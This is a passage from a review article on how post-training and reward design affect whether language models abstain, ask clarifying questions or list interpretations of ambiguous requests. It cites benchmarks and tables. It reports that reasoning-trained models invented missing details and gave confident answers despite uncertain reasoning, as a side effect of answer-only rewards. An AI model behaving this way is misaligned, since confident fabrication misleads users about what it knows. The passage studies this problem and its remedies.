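In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked at the training stages separately. Their benchmark combines 20 datasets and includes questions that lack a necessary detail, such as how much medicine to give a dog when the prescription is 5 milligrams per kilogram but the dog's weight is missing. They count a model as abstaining if it expresses uncertainty, asks for clarification or points out what is missing. They tested Tülu 3, a series of open models built on Llama 3.1, after instruction tuning, after preference training, and after reinforcement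 learning in which a program checked the answers.

Post-training made the models more accurate and generally better at abstaining when they should, but it helped little on questions with underspecified context. The final stage, which used program-checked answers, reduced abstention. In a separate comparison, two models with additional training in reasoning abstained 24 percent less on average than their counterparts without it. The reasoning-trained models often invented the missing information, and they gave definite answers even when their written reasoning expressed uncertainty.

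These results fit the scoring explanation better than a general claim that assistant training makes models commit to one reading. Abstention fell at the stage where a program checks only the final answer, so a model earns no reward for noticing that the dog's weight is missing. The earlier stages can teach a model to express uncertainty if the examples show it and the raters favor it.

This evidence is limited to models from 2024 and early 2025, and the model that judged whether a response abstained agreed with human labels 88 percent of the time. The question about the dog's dose also lacks a detail rather than having several readings, so a model that abstains there might still silently pick one reading of the telescope sentence.

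One of the 20 datasets is the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ). Its ambiguous questions mention two people but don't give enough information to tell which one the question is about, so the correct choice is that the answer cannot be determined. A good score on these would show that training can stop a model from relying on a stereotype. It would be weaker evidence that the model points out ambiguity unprompted, because the answer choices already include the correct option.

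### Base models have defaults too

The main objection to the post-training explanation is that five of the six models in the DUST experiments were base models, so training as an assistant could not have caused their results. Flan-T5, the one instruction-tuned model, did not stand out in the second experiment.

Other base models have also had strong defaults, including Codegen on AmP sentences and GPT-2 with "must", so a strong default does not require post-training.

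A defender of the explanation can reply that the DUST results do not show strong defaults, since the models barely responded even to sentences with one reading. The defender can also make a narrower claim, that post-training strengthens existing defaults and discourages a model from mentioning the alternatives. This claim predicts that a model will split its probability between readings more evenly before post-training than after, so evidence from base models alone cannot refute it.

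The claim about mentioning alternatives is harder to test on a base model, which may continue a question instead of answering it. Its failure to ask which reading the user meant would therefore not be comparable to an assistant's. Su and Cardie attributed the low rate of clarifying questions to training rewards without comparing assistants to base models, so their explanation remains a hypothesis.

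### Changing the score

If scoring encourages a model to commit, different scoring should discourage it. Two studies of factual questions support this prediction.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gave a model full reward for either a correct answer or an explicit expression of uncertainty, and none for a wrong answer. Before this training, Qwen3 8B rarely abstained. Afterward it abstained on 55.2 percent of questions in PopQA, a factual benchmark, and its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 22.3 to 40.2 percent. The model could have earned full reward by never answering, yet it still answered almost half the questions and mostly abstained where it would have been wrong. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for "I don't know" and found that the size of this reward controlled the trade-off between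 accuracy and wrong answers. Moderate rewards reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, especially in larger models.

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, speculate that raters prefer a complete answer based on a guess because they see only one turn of the conversation, and a clarifying question looks unhelpful until someone replies to it. For each ambiguous question, their method simulates replies from several users who have different answers in mind. A direct answer is scored by the share of users it satisfies, and a clarifying question by the share who get the right answer after replying. If seven of ten users mean one reading and three mean another, a direct answer can score at most 0.7, while a good clarifying question can score 1. Ties go to the direct answer, so a clarifying question that helps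 nobody is never preferred.

The researchers trained three base models and tested them on 1,960 AmbigQA questions, of which 1,172 were ambiguous. The table shows how well the final answers matched what the simulated users wanted, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, questions scored in one turn | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
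| Always asks, questions scored after the reply | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, scored after the reply | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Scoring after the reply produced better questions for all three models. But this comparison does not test the speculation about raters, because the one-turn reward model only ranked clarifying questions against one another, not against direct answers.

The models also did not learn to recognize ambiguity very well. The Llama 2 model that could choose whether to ask for clarification did so on about 56 percent of questions. Its choices agreed with the human labels 53.7 percent of the time, compared with 52.1 percent for choosing at random at the same rate. It was better at recognizing when its own direct answer would be correct. Asking also helped on unambiguous questions, where Llama 2's score rose from 25.4 to 38.3. The simulated user had the right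 answer, and although the researchers removed replies that contained it, the remaining replies could still have hinted at it.

### Training a model to list readings

A model can also cover several readings without asking the user anything. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Irina Saparina and Mirella Lapata trained a model to do this. For an ambiguous question, the reward was the share of accepted answers that the model gave, so if there were two, the reward was 0.5 for giving one and 1 for giving both. For a clear question, the reward was the share of the model's answers that were correct, so adding a wrong answer to the correct one lowered the reward from 1 to 0.5.

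The training data had to identify the accepted answers but didn't need written interpretations. The model, Qwen3 4B, reasoned about what the user might mean and then listed up to five interpretations, each with an answer. Clear questions outnumbered ambiguous ones in the original data, so the researchers repeated ambiguous questions until there were three for every clear one.

They tested the method on database questions and on questions about a passage in a conversation. In the table, "coverage" is the percentage of ambiguous questions for which the model gave every accepted answer, and "precision" is the percentage of its answers to clear questions that were correct.

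| Method | Database: coverage | Database: precision | Conversation: coverage | Conversation: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 3.8 | 18.8 | 45.5 | 40.6 |
| Imitating example answers | 58.8 | 74.7 | 20.3 | 70.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 74.1 | 74.7 | 61.0 | 40.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, original data mix | 9.2 | 81.7 | 15.5 | 82.1 |

The bottom row is the most informative about the scoring explanation. With the same reward but the original mix of questions, the model mostly went back to giving one answer. Saparina and Lapata suggest that clear questions are easier and so give a stronger, more consistent training signal.

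The reward itself provides another reason. Suppose a model cannot tell which questions are ambiguous, and a proportion q of them have two readings. Assuming it knows the answers, its average reward is

one answer: 1 − q/2

two answers: 1/2 + q/2

Giving two answers earns a higher reward than giving one only if q is above one half. In the original database questions, q was about 0.30, so one answer earned 0.85 and two earned 0.65. After rebalancing, q was 0.75, so one answer earned 0.625 and two earned 0.875. A reward that appears to encourage several readings can therefore still encourage commitment to one if ambiguous questions are rare in training. The trained model did not list two answers for every question, since its precision on clear database questions would then have been much lower.

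The training also carried over to another set of ambiguous database questions, where coverage was 49.1 percent, compared with 9.3 percent for prompting and 9.1 percent for imitation. Scores on general math and knowledge tests stayed about the same.

Sampling the original Qwen3 could not have produced the same result. With an ordinary prompt, ten samples never covered all the readings of any ambiguous database question. This is semantic collapse in a post-trained model, although the temperature of 0.7 and other sampling limits would have hidden some rarer answers.

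These interventions show that rewards can weaken a model's tendency to commit to one reading, but that tendency may have come from the pretraining text rather than from earlier rewards. A more direct test would post-train several copies of one base model on the same requests, varying only the reward for asking a question or listing readings. If the copies given no reward for either developed much stronger defaults than the others, the difference in rewards would be the cause.

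### The case for committing

An assistant that always asked users what they meant would be tiresome. If 95 percent of users mean the same thing by a request, the assistant would ask 20 questions for every wrong guess it prevented. A strong default is useful for such requests, and a reward that made the model ask anyway would make the model worse.

Some users also can't answer a clarifying question. In one of Saparina and Lapata's examples, a passage lists states that ruled Silesia at different times, and the user asks, "What other state ruled it?" To clarify, the user would have to know which centuries to choose between. A list of answers avoids this problem and takes only one turn. When the researchers built a system that asked open-ended questions instead, its best version covered all the readings of 63.4 percent of the ambiguous database questions, compared with 74.1 percent for the list.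 But they simulated the users and had not trained any model specifically to ask questions.

Lists also have drawbacks. The trained model's precision on clear conversational questions was 40.7 percent, so more than half of what it offered was wrong or unnecessary. Some requests would need impractically long lists, since about 7 percent of AmbigQA questions have more than five interpretations and one has 41. The researchers did not test whether people prefer a list, a question or a single answer.

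When one reading is much more likely than the rest, an assistant can answer that reading and briefly state its assumption, such as "assuming you mean the 1982 film". The user can correct a wrong guess, and if the guess is right, reading the extra words takes only a second or two. A grader that compares the final answer with a stored one gives no credit for stating the assumption, so training on its grades doesn't encourage the model to do so.
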